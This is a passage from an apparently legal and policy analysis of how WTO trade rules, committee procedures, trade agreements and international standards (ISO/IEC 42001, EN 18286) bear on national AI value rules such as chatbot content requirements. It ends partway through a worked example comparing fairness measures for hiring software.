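One objection to applying these tests to value rules is that nobody can measure the rules' effects. Statisticians can't count dignity or social harmony the way they count cigarettes. A panel would then have to accept whatever the government claims about a rule's effects or strike down every value rule for lack of proof.

The tobacco case offers a partial answer, because much of the evidence was indirect. Before Australia acted, no country had tried plain packaging, and researchers could not ethically run experiments to see who took up smoking. Instead, they tested whether plain packs were less appealing and made health warnings more noticeable. Other research linked these reactions to smoking. According to the McCabe Centre for Law and Cancer, the panel accepted this as a credible basis for the law. It was also willing to consider qualitative evidence, projections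 and reasoned hypotheses supported by evidence. The panel asked whether the research came from respected sources, used rigorous methods and supported coherent conclusions, but did not try to settle scientific disputes.

The later evidence was incomplete too. Smoking and cigarette sales fell faster after the change, but Australia had enlarged its health warnings at the same time, so the panel could not separate the effects of the two measures. Evidence on attempts to quit was mixed. The panel still found that the law contributed to its objective as part of a wider set of policies.

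A government that bans emotion inference could present evidence of the same kind. It could count the pupils exposed, interview them about whether they hide their feelings in front of the camera, and test whether the software misreads some ethnic groups more often than others. The comparison with tobacco is limited, though, because research on cigarette packs eventually led to something measurable, the number of people who smoked, while research on dignity may never produce more than interviews and expert judgement. No panel has yet decided whether that is enough for an AI rule.

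Under Article 2.2, this uncertainty mostly hurts the complaining country, which has to prove that the rule contributes nothing to its goal or that a milder one would work as well. None of the final rulings on clove cigarettes, tuna, meat labels and plain packaging found a breach of that article. Under Article 2.1, uncertainty is riskier for the government that made the rule, because once a complainant shows that imports suffer, the government needs a convincing reason for each distinction that hurts them. If China required imported cars' voice assistants to refuse 97% of forbidden questions but domestic ones only 95%, it would have to show that the imported assistants posed a greater risk. Appealing to social harmony would not explain the two-point difference.

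## Notification, trade concerns and AI clauses in trade agreements

Few disagreements over product rules reach a dispute panel. More often, governments send one another draft rules, ask questions and complain in committee meetings in Geneva. Some have also signed trade agreements promising to cooperate on AI. These methods are cheaper than litigation and start earlier, but a government can go through all of them without changing its rule.

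### From a draft rule to a revised one

The TBT Agreement sets out most of the procedure. The TBT Committee, which is open to all WTO members, has added recommendations over the years. Suppose a country wants to require talking dolls to avoid religious topics:

1. Draft: the regulator writes the rule and announces early on that it plans to introduce it.
2. Notification: the government sends the WTO a notice if the rule may significantly affect trade and does not follow a relevant international standard. The notice names the products covered and the rule's objective.
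3. Comments: other members have a reasonable time to comment in writing. The committee recommends at least 60 days.
4. Bilateral answers: the government must discuss these comments on request and take them into account, but it does not have to accept them.
5. Specific trade concern: a member that is still dissatisfied can raise a question or objection at one of the committee's regular meetings, and other members can support it.
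6. Revision: the government adopts the rule, with or without changes, and normally waits at least six months before applying it.

In an emergency, the government may adopt the rule first and notify it afterwards. Members can also raise concerns about rules that a government never notified or that are already in force.

*Digital trade in the WTO TBT Committee* (Locks, 2023), a presentation by a WTO legal counsellor, describes the notification system as an opportunity for global public consultation. Companies can sign up for email alerts about new drafts that affect their products and markets. A doll maker can therefore object while the rule is still easy for the regulator to change.

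By late 2025, WTO members had sent more than 61,000 notifications and raised 886 specific trade concerns, according to Lachmann's *Technical Dialogue or Political Statements?* (2025). In mid-2012 the totals were about 15,000 and 350. Members have started only 57 disputes involving the Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT) Agreement, and 11 of those led to findings on it. According to the WTO's monitoring report of November 2025, the TBT Committee discussed 201 concerns over the year under review, 11 of them persistent. The committee discussed 79 concerns at its 100th meeting on 10–13 November 2026, according to the WTO's *Director-General praises work of Technical Barriers to Trade Committee at 100th meeting* (2026). Members reported progress on three older concerns, including one about Indonesia's halal law.

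It is harder to say how often a concern leads to a change. Bertelsmann Stiftung (2020) found that trading partners address most concerns and that only a handful become disputes. But the TBT Committee's records list just 12 of 886 concerns as resolved and 13 as partially resolved, mainly because members rarely report the outcome. The Council for Trade in Goods, to which the committee answers, now asks members to report outcomes for concerns raised in the council itself. They have reported 35% of its 241 concerns as fully or partially resolved, according to the WTO's *Goods Council agrees to modernize notification reporting, reviews trade concerns* (2026). That share is probably a better guide than the committee's, although the council handles many other kinds of trade barrier.

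### The AI Act in the TBT Committee

Few AI rules have become trade concerns. Lachmann counted 47 concerns about digital products raised in the TBT Committee up to the summer of 2025, 25 of them since 2020. None has turned into a dispute. Many are about cybersecurity or telecommunications, and the EU's AI Act is the only general AI law among the examples Lachmann discusses.

The EU notified its draft of the act on 11 November 2021 (G/TBT/N/EU/850). Da Fonseca Azevedo reproduces the objectives stated in the notification: preventing deceptive practices and protecting consumers, protecting health or safety, quality requirements, and harmonisation. Fundamental rights are not on this list, although the description of the draft that Locks quotes does mention them. The EU thus presented a value rule largely as consumer protection and product safety, which makes legal sense because Article 2.2 names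 several of the listed objectives. But if the EU later defended a ban as protecting human dignity, a complainant could ask why the notification had not included dignity among its objectives.

The notification covered AI systems whether or not they were part of a physical product, so the EU told other members about software that a panel might treat as a service. A government can notify a rule without accepting that the TBT Agreement applies to it. In 2016 and 2017, when other members complained about a Chinese draft rule on insurers' computer systems, China replied that restrictions on storing data and sending it abroad were outside the agreement. It said it had notified the draft only "to show good will". Lachmann finds that governments have recently stopped arguing that their rules fall outside the agreement, and the EU did not use this argument to avoid discussing the AI Act.

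China raised a specific trade concern about the act in March 2022 and again in July. Its eight initial points included requests for a narrower definition of an AI system and changes to the penalties. The EU replied that its definition overlapped with the OECD's. China later dropped its request to change the definition, although the EU had not met it. The final definition differs from the draft's but is still broad. Lachmann concludes that the EU used the discussions to explain the act rather than to take suggestions.

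The act changed considerably before it became law in 2024. For instance, EU legislators added duties for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, but they did so in their own negotiations, not in response to China's concern. An early consultation can quickly become outdated when both the technology and the law are changing. A foreign company that had read only the 2021 draft would have missed these duties.

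Lachmann cites an earlier study of the EU's chemicals law that reached a similar result. It found that trade concerns contributed at most to secondary and technical amendments, and that the EU's internal process mattered much more. Secondary changes can still be useful to AI companies, because a clearer definition or a longer transition period may save them a good deal of money even if the value behind the rule stays the same.

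The other two governments' value rules fit this procedure less well. The United States has no duty under the TBT Agreement to notify its truth-seeking and neutrality principles, because they are purchasing specifications. China can argue that its chatbot rules regulate a service and so fall under the GATS. The GATS requires members to report new laws that significantly affect trade in sectors they have opened, but not to circulate drafts for comment.

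### When a complaint gets results

Concerns about Chinese cybersecurity rules have had very different outcomes. By February 2020, China had announced that it had abandoned the draft on insurers' computer systems. In 2009, it narrowed its rules on information security products to government procurement. This was a concession to foreign companies that sold to private customers, but it also took the rules outside the TBT Agreement, so companies that sold to the government could no longer rely on that agreement.

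By contrast, members raised concerns about China's Cybersecurity Law 26 times and about its encryption law 27 times between 2017 and November 2025. At a meeting in June 2018, both sides mostly referred back to their statements from the previous meeting. According to Lachmann, such exchanges are most likely when a government has a strong political commitment to its rule, as with the EU's AI Act.

Repeating a complaint can be useful because it forces the other government to keep justifying its rule in public and shows that the complainant still has not accepted it. India repeatedly postponed a set of telecommunications rules while other members raised concerns about them 30 times over almost ten years, and Lachmann thinks the pressure may have contributed to the delays. But a government may also repeat a complaint mainly to satisfy companies at home, without expecting any result.

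Committee discussions therefore seem most promising for the unintended differences that Fritz and colleagues found between AI rulebooks. If two countries both want to prevent discrimination but ask for test results in different formats, officials can agree on one format. They are much less likely to agree on what a chatbot should say about June 1989, because a Chinese official who gave way in Geneva would be changing a political decision made in Beijing.

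### Binding rulings in late 2026

A government that cannot resolve a concern in the committee can request a dispute panel. Brazil requested one on 24 November 2026 over American import duties (WTO, *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States*, 2026). But the losing side can block the panel's ruling by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the appeal.

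Some members have created a substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA). They agree in advance that arbitrators will hear any appeal of a panel ruling in a dispute between them, and that both sides will accept the result. Pauwelyn's *The WTO's Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA)* (2023) describes how the system works in light of its first award. The United Kingdom joined in 2025 because it saw no immediate prospect of resolving the deadlock, according to the government strategy quoted in IELP Blog's *The UK Joins the MPIA* (2025).

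The arrangement covered 58 WTO members and 59.5% of world trade when Viet Nam joined, according to Alchempro's *EU welcomes Vietnam to WTO's alternative arbitration arrangement*. Barbados later became the 60th member. The WTO's *Supporting the Rules-Based Multilateral Trading System*, a ministerial statement from March 2026, lists China, the EU, Japan and the United Kingdom among the participants, but not the United States or India.

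The outcome of a dispute over AI value rules thus depends on who is involved. If China challenged the AI Act, or the EU challenged China's chatbot rules, the losing side could appeal only to the arbitrators, and the case would end in a binding decision. If either of them challenged an American rule for private AI sales and won, the United States could block the ruling with an appeal. If the United States won a case against China or the EU, the losing side could block the ruling in the same way.

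The deadlock also gives older rulings less weight. A WTO ruling formally binds only the governments in that dispute, but panels used to follow the Appellate Body's earlier reasoning closely, partly because it could reverse them if they did not. That pressure has largely gone. The rulings on seals, tuna and cigarettes are still the best available guide to how a panel would treat an AI rule, and lawyers on both sides would cite them, but a panel or a group of arbitrators could now depart from them more easily. New rulings are also scarce. Lachmann identified no new findings on the TBT Agreement between the end of November 2024 and late 2025.

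Governments show little urgency about repairing the WTO's dispute settlement system. Seun writes in *The WTO's Tale of Two Dispute Systems* that they reduced its reform to a "footnote" at the ministerial conference in Yaoundé in March 2026. Even a working Appellate Body might not produce many AI cases. Lachmann suggests that governments may hesitate to have a rule declared unlawful if they might want a similar one themselves. China, for example, would have mixed feelings about a ruling that left governments little room to regulate AI.

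### What AI clauses oblige governments to do

A trade agreement between a few countries can go further than WTO law, but most AI clauses do not require much. Da Fonseca Azevedo, writing in 2024, cites a database of digital trade provisions that listed five agreements with specific AI provisions:

- the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement (DEPA) between Singapore, Chile and New Zealand
- the Australia–Singapore digital economy agreement
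- the UK–Singapore digital economy agreement
- the Korea–Singapore digital partnership agreement
- the UK–New Zealand free trade agreement

Most of these clauses encourage the parties to cooperate on frameworks for trustworthy, safe and ethical AI. In DEPA, for example, the parties must "endeavour" to promote such frameworks and to take account of internationally recognised principles such as fairness and transparency. This only requires them to try, so a government that held a few meetings and then wrote an incompatible AI law would probably not have broken the duty.

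The UK–Singapore agreement is the broadest of the five, also covering diversity, technical standards, algorithmic transparency, opportunities for joint testing, and investment. Suppose Singapore required chatbots to avoid answers that could inflame religious tensions, and a British company found the rule too vague. Britain could use the agreement to ask for an explanation and suggest that regulators from both countries test a chatbot together. If they agreed on 95 of 100 answers, the company would know which five were in dispute. But the AI clause would not give Britain a right to have the chatbot admitted to Singapore.

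Da Fonseca Azevedo notes that none of the five agreements addresses how AI could affect human rights, including privacy. The parties therefore promised to work together on ethical AI without settling some of the questions they were most likely to disagree about, which made the clauses easier to sign. Digital trade agreements can contain firmer obligations in other clauses, such as those on when a government may demand a program's source code.

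The EU may soon seek more AI clauses. In May 2026 the European Parliament adopted a non-binding resolution, *Opportunities and challenges presented by a comprehensive artificial intelligence strategy* (European Parliament, 2026), asking the European Commission to include cooperation between AI regulators in all future digital trade agreements. Parliament also called for a WTO working group on AI, and for using international standards and the TBT Agreement's transparency rules to keep different AI laws from becoming unjustified trade barriers.

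The Parliament also wants every participating country to meet a global minimum of protection against the most serious AI risks, or a common floor. It proposes that a coalition of like-minded countries move faster towards high standards, which is compatible with a floor because countries remain free to do more. But the Parliament also wants to promote the AI Act as an international benchmark, and other governments may wonder whether dialogue would then lead the EU to change anything. The Parliament's preference for partners with democratic values would also make the coalition an unlikely place to resolve differences with China.

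### The e-commerce agreement

A group of WTO members has negotiated an Agreement on Electronic Commerce, which could have been a natural place for rules on AI. According to da Fonseca Azevedo, the text that negotiators settled in July 2024 covers subjects such as electronic signatures, paperless trading, spam, consumer protection and personal data. They could not agree on source code and cross-border data flows, so they left both out. It is unclear whether the agreement applies to AI in general.

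Its legal status is also in dispute. The agreement has 67 participants, about 40% of the WTO's members, but adding it to the WTO's rules requires consensus among all members. The group therefore announced interim arrangements in March 2026. China, the EU, Japan and the United Kingdom are among the governments named in the WTO's *Declaration on Interim Arrangements for the Agreement on Electronic Commerce* (2026).

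Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026) describes a long debate in July about the deal's WTO status. Pakistan said it had no problem with the agreement's content but objected to the use of WTO staff and institutions without the members' consent. India feared this would set a precedent. The United States said the deal "is not a WTO agreement". On 24 September, the group's coordinators circulated written answers to India's questions.

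The outcome of this dispute matters less to a company selling a chatbot than what the agreement contains. Participants could make electronic contracts and invoices easier to use across borders and still require chatbots to give contradictory answers about history in different countries. But the dispute does suggest that a binding WTO treaty on AI values is a remote prospect, since members cannot agree on how to adopt even a text that avoids most of the contentious questions.

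### Services and poorer countries

The committee route works best for goods. Members can also raise concerns about services in the Council for Trade in Services, but Lachmann found only six about digital measures there up to the summer of 2025. Members have since raised more. In June 2026 China criticized a proposed revision of the EU's Cybersecurity Act, as Kanth reports in *WTO* (2026). The proposal would let the EU identify countries that pose cybersecurity concerns partly on the basis of "non-technical risks". China called this disguised protectionism and cited the EU's promises to open several computer services to foreign companies. A member could make a similar complaint about a chatbot rule, but without a notified draft it would probably come later than a complaint about a rule for dolls.

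Poorer countries make little use of the system for digital products. All but one of the 47 digital concerns in the TBT Committee involved China, the EU or the United States as complainant, supporter or target. Smaller developing countries do raise concerns about other products, so they know how the procedure works. Some may have few AI exports to defend, while others may lack officials who can assess how a long foreign AI law would affect local companies and write comments within 60 days.

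This also matters for countries that import AI but export none. If a developer adjusts its chatbot to meet EU or Chinese rules and then sells the same version in Kenya, Kenyan users get a product shaped by a discussion in which Kenya took no part. The easiest way for a small government to be heard is to support a concern that a larger one has already raised, which takes only a short statement. But the small government has to agree with that concern, and a concern about compliance costs may not cover whether a chatbot answers well in Swahili.

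## Common standards: what they settled for products and what they can settle for AI

Governments can avoid many trade disputes by basing their rules on the same international standards. The TBT Agreement encourages this, and it has often worked for toys and car parts. Common standards worked much less well for hormones in beef, where the countries disagreed about more than the size of the risk.

### The duty to use international standards

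Under Article 2.4 of the *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, a government that needs a technical regulation must use the relevant international standard, or the relevant parts of it, as a basis if that standard exists or is nearly finished. It may depart from a standard that would be "ineffective or inappropriate" for its legitimate objective. The treaty's examples of reasons are climate, geography and technological problems. A battery standard written for mild winters may be useless in northern Canada. Moral differences are not listed, but the treaty introduces its examples with "for instance", so other reasons can qualify.

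Article 2.5 gives countries a reason to follow international standards closely. If a rule is in accordance with a relevant international standard and pursues an objective named in Article 2.2, a panel presumes that the rule is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade. The complaining country can still rebut this presumption, and the presumption does not protect the rule against a claim of discrimination.

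Many value rules can't qualify for this presumption, because Article 2.2 names neither public morals nor fundamental rights. Suppose international standards existed for talking toys. A ban on toys that deceive children could qualify, since the prevention of deception is on the list, but a ban on toys that insult a religion could not, even if it copied a standard word for word. The government could still defend the second ban without the presumption.

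The duty in Article 2.4 is also fairly loose. Wijkström and McDaniels (2013) point out in *International Standards and the WTO TBT Agreement* that governments have some freedom to choose a standard and decide how to use it. This freedom has caused friction in the TBT Committee, in negotiations and in disputes.

### What makes a standard international

The TBT Agreement doesn't say which organisations write international standards. In 2000 the TBT Committee adopted six principles for making them, which the WTO (2017) reprints in a collection of the committee's decisions:

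- Transparency: the body announces its plans early, circulates drafts and leaves time for written comments.
- Openness: relevant bodies from at least all WTO members can join, without discrimination, and take part at every stage.
- Impartiality and consensus: the process favours no supplier, country or region, and tries to reconcile conflicting arguments.
- Effectiveness and relevance: the standard responds to real regulatory and market needs, and where possible says how a product must perform, not how to design it.
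- Coherence: standards bodies avoid duplicating or contradicting one another's work.
- Development dimension: the body looks for practical ways to help developing countries participate.

McDaniels, Molina and Wijkström (2018), in *How Does the Regular Work of WTO Influence Regional Trade Agreements?*, call this decision arguably the committee's most important in more than twenty years and examine how far 260 regional trade agreements have taken it up. According to the WTO, speakers at the committee's 100th meeting in November 2026 still stressed both the principles and the shortage of money and experts that keeps many poorer countries from using them.

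Under the fourth principle, international standards should not favour the characteristics or requirements of particular countries when others have different needs or interests. A global standard on values, such as one on what chatbots may say about religion, would be hard to write without favouring some countries over others.

In the first tuna ruling, Mexico argued that the United States should have used the definition of "dolphin-safe" from an international dolphin conservation agreement. The Appellate Body disagreed because the agreement was not open to all countries; new ones could join only by invitation. The same reasoning would apply if a coalition of democracies wrote an AI standard and kept China out. Its members could adopt the standard, but Article 2.4 would not oblige anyone to use it.

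### Peruvian sardines

*EC – Sardines* showed that a rule could fail under Article 2.4. A 1989 European regulation reserved the name "sardines" for one species, *Sardina pilchardus*, found mainly in the eastern North Atlantic, the Mediterranean and the Black Sea. Peru exports a related Pacific fish, *Sardinops sagax*. A standard from the Codex Alimentarius Commission, the food standards body of two United Nations agencies, covers both species and nineteen others. It reserves the plain name "sardines" for the European fish but lets sellers use the word for the others with a qualifier, as in "Peruvian sardines".

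The EU, which the WTO then called the European Communities, made four arguments on this point, and the WTO Appellate Body's *European Communities* (2002) rejects all of them:

- The EU said that only standards adopted by consensus count. The Appellate Body held that the TBT Agreement doesn't require consensus, and nothing in the record showed that Codex had lacked it.
- The EU said it had used the part of the standard that reserves the plain name for the European fish. The Appellate Body replied that a government must take account of all the relevant parts, including those it dislikes.
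- The EU said that a "rational relationship" between its rule and the standard was enough. The Appellate Body required a much closer one, and held that a rule that contradicts a standard cannot be based on it.
- The EU said that European shoppers understood "sardines" to mean only *Sardina pilchardus*, so the standard would mislead them. The evidence did not establish this for most member states.

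The EU did win one point. The panel had required it to prove that the Codex standard was unsuitable, but the Appellate Body instead required Peru to prove that the standard was both effective and appropriate, which Peru had done. USTR's *Trade Description of Sardines* records that the two sides notified a settlement on 25 July 2003. The EU now lets sellers call other species "sardines" if they include the scientific name.

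Peru accepted the EU's objectives of market transparency, consumer protection and fair competition, so the dispute depended on a question of fact about shoppers. A dispute over a value rule could end differently. If an international standard allowed emotion inference in schools with families' consent, a complete ban would contradict it. But a complainant would also have to show that the standard could achieve the country's objective. If that objective was to expose no pupil to emotion inference, the standard couldn't achieve it, just like the opt-out for tablets.

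Article 2.4 therefore constrains governments most when they share the standard's aim but prefer their own way of achieving it. That would still cover many AI rules, because governments with similar priorities often write different requirements.

### Europe's New Approach

Until the mid-1980s, European governments tried to write technical detail into European law. Each government had a veto, and some directives took more than a decade. In May 1985 the governments adopted the New Approach, which drew on a 1973 law for electrical goods, the ancestor of the directive that covers toasters today. The legislature would agree only on essential requirements, such as that a product must not endanger its user. European standards bodies would then work out the details, and a product that followed their standards would be legally presumed to meet the requirements, as a toaster is today.

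Toys show how well this can work. European law bans choking hazards in toys for children under three. The standard tests for this with a cylinder a little under 32 millimetres wide, and a toy fails if a loose part fits entirely inside. Any laboratory can repeat the test, and American regulators use a cylinder of the same width. Everyone already agreed that children should be safe, so the test's designers did not have to debate it.

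The New Approach also had strong political support. From 1987 governments could pass most single-market laws by qualified majority, so a single government could no longer block a directive. They had a reason to agree on common requirements, because EU law already obliged them to admit many goods made under one another's rules. They could also challenge an inadequate standard and take dangerous products off the market.

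This is hard to copy globally. The standards bodies could concentrate on details because a common legislature had already settled the aims. China, the European Union and the United States have no such legislature, so if they asked engineers to write a standard for "harmless" chatbots, the engineers would first have to decide what counts as harmless.

### Two ways to approve a car

Car safety is easier to measure than harmlessness, yet the world still has two main systems of vehicle rules.

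Under a 1958 United Nations agreement, a government authority approves a type of headlamp, brake or seat belt before the manufacturer sells it. Other countries that apply the same UN regulation then accept the approval. The part carries a circled E and a number for the country that approved it, such as E1 for Germany. Governments can choose which of the more than 150 regulations to apply, which makes joining the agreement easier. Most European countries, Japan and Australia take part.

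The United States does not require government approval before a vehicle is sold. Under a 1966 law, carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards. The regulator later buys and tests some of the cars and orders recalls if they fail. Because American officials have no procedure for approving a headlamp before sale, the United States could not accept the UN system just by changing a few numbers in its standards.

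Carmakers can easily accommodate some technical differences between the two systems. UN rules require amber turn signals at the rear, while American rules allow red or amber, so amber lamps satisfy both. Other differences cost carmakers more to accommodate. American crash rules include tests with unbelted dummies, whereas the UN's frontal crash tests use belted ones. Engineers can measure the forces on either dummy, but they can't measure how much a carmaker should do for people who refuse to wear a seat belt.

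In 1998 the United States, the EU, Japan and others created a second agreement, which let them write common technical rules without accepting one another's approvals. A country that votes for a rule must start its own procedure for adopting it but doesn't have to adopt the same text. The agreement has produced some shared requirements and tests, while each side has kept its own way of enforcing them.

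The main obstacle was probably the difficulty of changing institutions. Each system has its own regulators and test programmes, and American carmakers also design their checks with recalls and lawsuits in mind. AI rules are newer, so governments have less to rebuild, but they are forming similar habits. The EU relies on assessment before the sale, while American agencies rely on vendors' documents and contract terms. Even if the EU and the US used the same test for bias, they could disagree about who should run it and when.

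### Close votes on hormones and ractopamine

Codex usually decides by consensus, but in July 1995 its members voted on residue limits for growth hormones in beef. The limits passed by 33 votes to 29, with 7 abstentions. In July 2012 members voted 69 to 67, again with 7 abstentions, to adopt a limit for ractopamine, a feed additive that makes pigs and cattle leaner. The limit was 10 micrograms per kilogram of muscle meat.

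In both cases, an international expert committee had found residues within the limits to be safe. The United States and other meat exporters thought that settled the matter. Some of the opposition was about measurable risk. The EU's food safety authority thought there was too little evidence on ractopamine's effects in humans, and China was concerned about people who eat lungs and other organs, where residues can be higher. But European governments also argued that their consumers did not want meat from animals drugged merely to make them grow faster, and a more accurate residue test would not have changed their minds about that.

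In 1995 Codex members tried to make room for such disagreements. They adopted the principle that members who agree on the necessary level of health protection but object to a standard on other grounds may decline to accept it without preventing the others from adopting it. This makes sense if accepting a standard is voluntary. But the WTO had opened that January, and its food safety treaty, the SPS Agreement, requires governments to base their measures on international standards and names Codex as the source for food. Ignoring a Codex limit had become legally risky, so members had more reason to fight over each vote.

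The hormone vote mattered in *EC – Hormones*. The EU had banned imports of beef from hormone-treated cattle since 1989, and the United States and Canada challenged the ban in 1996. The Appellate Body ruled in 1998 that a measure can be based on an international standard without conforming to it, and that a government may choose more protection than the standard provides. The EU still lost because it had not based the ban on an adequate assessment of the risks.

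The EU kept its ban on hormone-treated beef anyway. From 1999 the United States imposed retaliatory duties on European goods worth $116.8 million a year. In a 2009 compromise, the EU opened a larger quota for beef from untreated cattle. European shoppers kept their hormone-free beef and American farmers regained some sales, but the Codex standard did not produce a common rule.

Taiwan, which had been under American pressure to admit treated beef, adopted the 10-microgram limit for beef within weeks of the ractopamine vote. The EU and China kept their bans. A close vote could help a government that was already considering a change, but it did little to persuade governments with firm objections.

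An AI standard adopted by such a margin could still count in a WTO dispute, because the *Sardines* ruling does not require consensus. Governments that lost the vote could justify departing from the standard more easily than the EU could with beef. The SPS Agreement requires a scientific basis for stricter food rules, whereas Article 2.4 lets a government depart from a standard that does not suit its own legitimate objective. The government would still have to defend that objective. Even if the standard counted legally, 69 votes for and 67 against would be a poor basis for trust.

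### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

The best-known international AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, avoids this problem by letting the organisations that use it choose the values. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published it in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to control its AI.

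An organisation that follows the standard has to decide which of its activities the system covers, adopt an AI policy and make named people responsible. It assesses risks, including the possible effects of its AI on individuals and society. It then selects controls, compares them with a list in the standard and justifies leaving out any that are listed. It must also keep records, audit itself, have senior managers review the results and correct what goes wrong.

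ISO/IEC 42001 does not require a particular moral outcome. Suppose a company in Shanghai aims to refuse 97% of questions that violate core socialist values, and a company in Boston wants its model to answer the same questions truthfully. Both could meet the standard if they assigned responsibility, measured their results and acted on failures. A customer could learn from a certificate that each company manages its AI systematically, but not whether they would approve of the answers.

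This is why countries with different values can use the same standard. China made it a national standard in 2024, and Europe has adopted it too. ISO's voting rules also favour uncontroversial texts. A draft needs the support of two thirds of the participating members that vote, and it fails if more than a quarter of all votes are negative, so the ractopamine limit would not have passed under these rules.

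A process standard is useful mainly when a national rule specifies which values to protect. Sceptics can fairly say that a standard compatible with every value protects none of them, since a company could keep perfect records of a discriminatory hiring tool. But those records would help a regulator with a clear rule against discrimination find out what happened.

### European standards for the AI Act

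The EU is using the New Approach for the AI Act. The act sets requirements for high-risk systems, and the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing standards on subjects such as risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy. The European Commission asked for them in 2023 and originally wanted them by April 2025.

The European standards supporting the AI Act were late. In October 2025, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* announced exceptional measures to make the key standards available by the last quarter of 2026. One was to have a small group of experts already involved in the work finish six of the most delayed drafts. A smaller group can work faster, but fewer people then take part in settling disputed wording. A month later the full committee met in Copenhagen, where the Commission again stressed that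 the standards were urgent, as CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act* reports. The European trade union confederation attended, so the discussion included more than companies and engineers.

The first standard, EN 18286, came out in July 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a quality management standard for organisations that provide AI systems, in any sector. Before accepting a standard, the Commission reviews whether it accurately reflects the act's requirements, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The reference to EN 18286 appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. A provider that follows the standard is now presumed to meet the corresponding duties, more than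 a year before they apply.

But the presumption covers only the requirements that the standard covers. A company can use EN 18286 to show that it has a proper quality management system. It still has to show by other means that its grading software is accurate and that its training data is suitable, until the standards on those subjects are finished and the Commission accepts them.

The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't match the act's requirements for quality management, according to the British standards organisation BSI (2026), so Europe could not rely on it, though doing so might have saved time. For example, the act demands a strategy for regulatory compliance, including conformity assessment, which ISO/IEC 42001 does not supply. BSI sells standards and related services, so it benefits when companies need both the international standard and the European one. But the gap is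 real, because the European standard follows the structure of the act, while the international one has to work in countries with no such law.

An exporter could complain that the EU should have based its rule on the international standard, but the claim would face several obstacles. A standard about how an organisation manages itself may not count as a product standard under the TBT Agreement. If it does, the two texts still don't contradict each other as the sardine rules did. In practice, companies already using ISO/IEC 42001 face an added duty. BSI's *BS EN 18286:2026* says they can map their existing management system onto the act's obligations.

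EN 18286 is also a European standard rather than an international one, because only bodies from European countries can be full members of CEN and CENELEC. Article 2.4 therefore does not require Brazil or Japan to use it. They may copy it because their companies want to sell in Europe, but that would reflect the size of the European market rather than agreement on the standard.

### A common label for AI systems

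In *Position* (August 2026), Wasi, Islam and colleagues propose "ISO-like" protocols to standardise the evidence that accompanies an AI system. Each system would carry a machine-readable file, which they compare to a nutrition label. The file would identify the system and its developer, describe its purpose and training data, report measures of bias and energy use, and list known limitations.

One of their examples is a system that helps hospitals decide which patients to treat first. Its label gives the system's scores on two measures of bias, the carbon emissions from its training and the electricity it uses per thousand uses. The label also carries a warning that nobody has validated the system for children. A hospital or regulator in another country could read the same label and apply its own limits to the numbers.

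The proposal leaves those limits to national law. Where countries define fairness differently, the developer states on the label which definition it used, which groups it compared and what result it got. The paper acknowledges that no definition is universally correct. This is close to the arrangement in which countries share vocabulary, documentation and test methods but keep their own values.

Developers could still cheat by choosing an easy test, because a digital signature proves only that nobody has changed the numbers since the developer signed the file. Wasi and colleagues therefore want independent auditors to repeat evaluations on the same data, developers to explain why they chose a particular measure, and regulators to keep checking systems after the sale.

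They expect purchasing rules to spread the label faster than a treaty could. Their precedent is the software bill of materials, a list of a program's components, which became a common security requirement after an American executive order in 2021. Federal agencies already have to ask AI vendors for a summary "card", so they might welcome a standard format.

The proposal would help less with the hardest political differences. For China, the paper suggests standard fields for the system's identity, use, official registration and security controls. These fields would show that a chatbot had completed a Chinese filing, but not how it answered questions about history. A national extension could add the chatbot's refusal rate on the Chinese question bank. A Chinese official would find that useful, but an American agency might take it as a reason not to buy the model.

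### How much of a test can be common

Vocabulary is the easiest part of a standard to share. If a chatbot declines to summarise a banned book but names a library that has a copy, one tester may record a refusal and another a partial answer. Two countries can agree on a definition of refusal without agreeing on which books to ban. Drawing on other industries, Faveri and colleagues recommend establishing definitions and measurement standards early. American and Chinese experts already work together in ISO's AI committee, which published a common vocabulary in 2022.

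Documentation is nearly as easy, as long as countries ask for compatible information. Developers can use a common form to state when they trained a model, which languages it supports and what changed in the last update. Governments may still disagree about what must stay secret. A Chinese regulator may want a list of blocked keywords that the company would rather not show to anyone else.

Test methods need more care because a chatbot test has several steps. The tester chooses the questions, puts them to the model, judges the answers and counts the results. Countries can share methods for putting questions to the model and counting the results even if their questions have nothing in common.

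Countries could benefit from a common standard for how many questions to ask a model and how to report the uncertainty, even if each country chooses its own questions. The Chinese minimum, for example, is 285 refusals in a sample of 300 forbidden questions. A model that would refuse exactly 95% of all such questions would fail this test more than 40% of the time by chance, if the 300 were drawn at random. The margin of error is about plus or minus 2.5 percentage points. With 3,000 questions, it would shrink to about 0.8.

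A common method is not enough when laboratories have to judge the content of answers. Two laboratories that share a definition of refusal will probably count similar numbers of refusals. But if they have to decide which of the same 300 answers harm the national image, one may object to 15 and the other to 60. More detailed instructions would bring their results closer together, but those instructions would contain the value on which the countries differ. Each country could write its own instructions and let foreign laboratories apply them, but the countries would then share only the forms and statistics.

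### When two measures of fairness conflict

A more basic objection is that choosing what to measure is a value judgement. Standards bodies could make that judgement for everyone while calling it technical work. This can happen even when nobody disputes the data, as hiring software shows.

Suppose 200 people apply for jobs, 100 from the north of a country and 100 from the south. Of these, 60 northerners and 30 southerners are qualified. The employer has 90 interview places and wants software to fill them fairly. Wasi and colleagues mention two measures that it could use:

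- Equalised odds: qualified people have the same chance of an interview in both groups, and so do unqualified people.
- Disparate impact: the tester divides the lower group's selection rate by the higher group's. A ratio of 1 means that both groups get interviews at the same rate.

The employer considers two shortlists. The first contains exactly the qualified applicants. The second takes 45 people from each region.

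| Result | First shortlist | Second shortlist |
|---|---|---|
| Northerners interviewed | 60 of 100 | 45 of 100 |
| Southerners interviewed | 30 of 100 | 45 of 100 |
| Qualified northerners left out | 0 of 60 | 15 of 60 |
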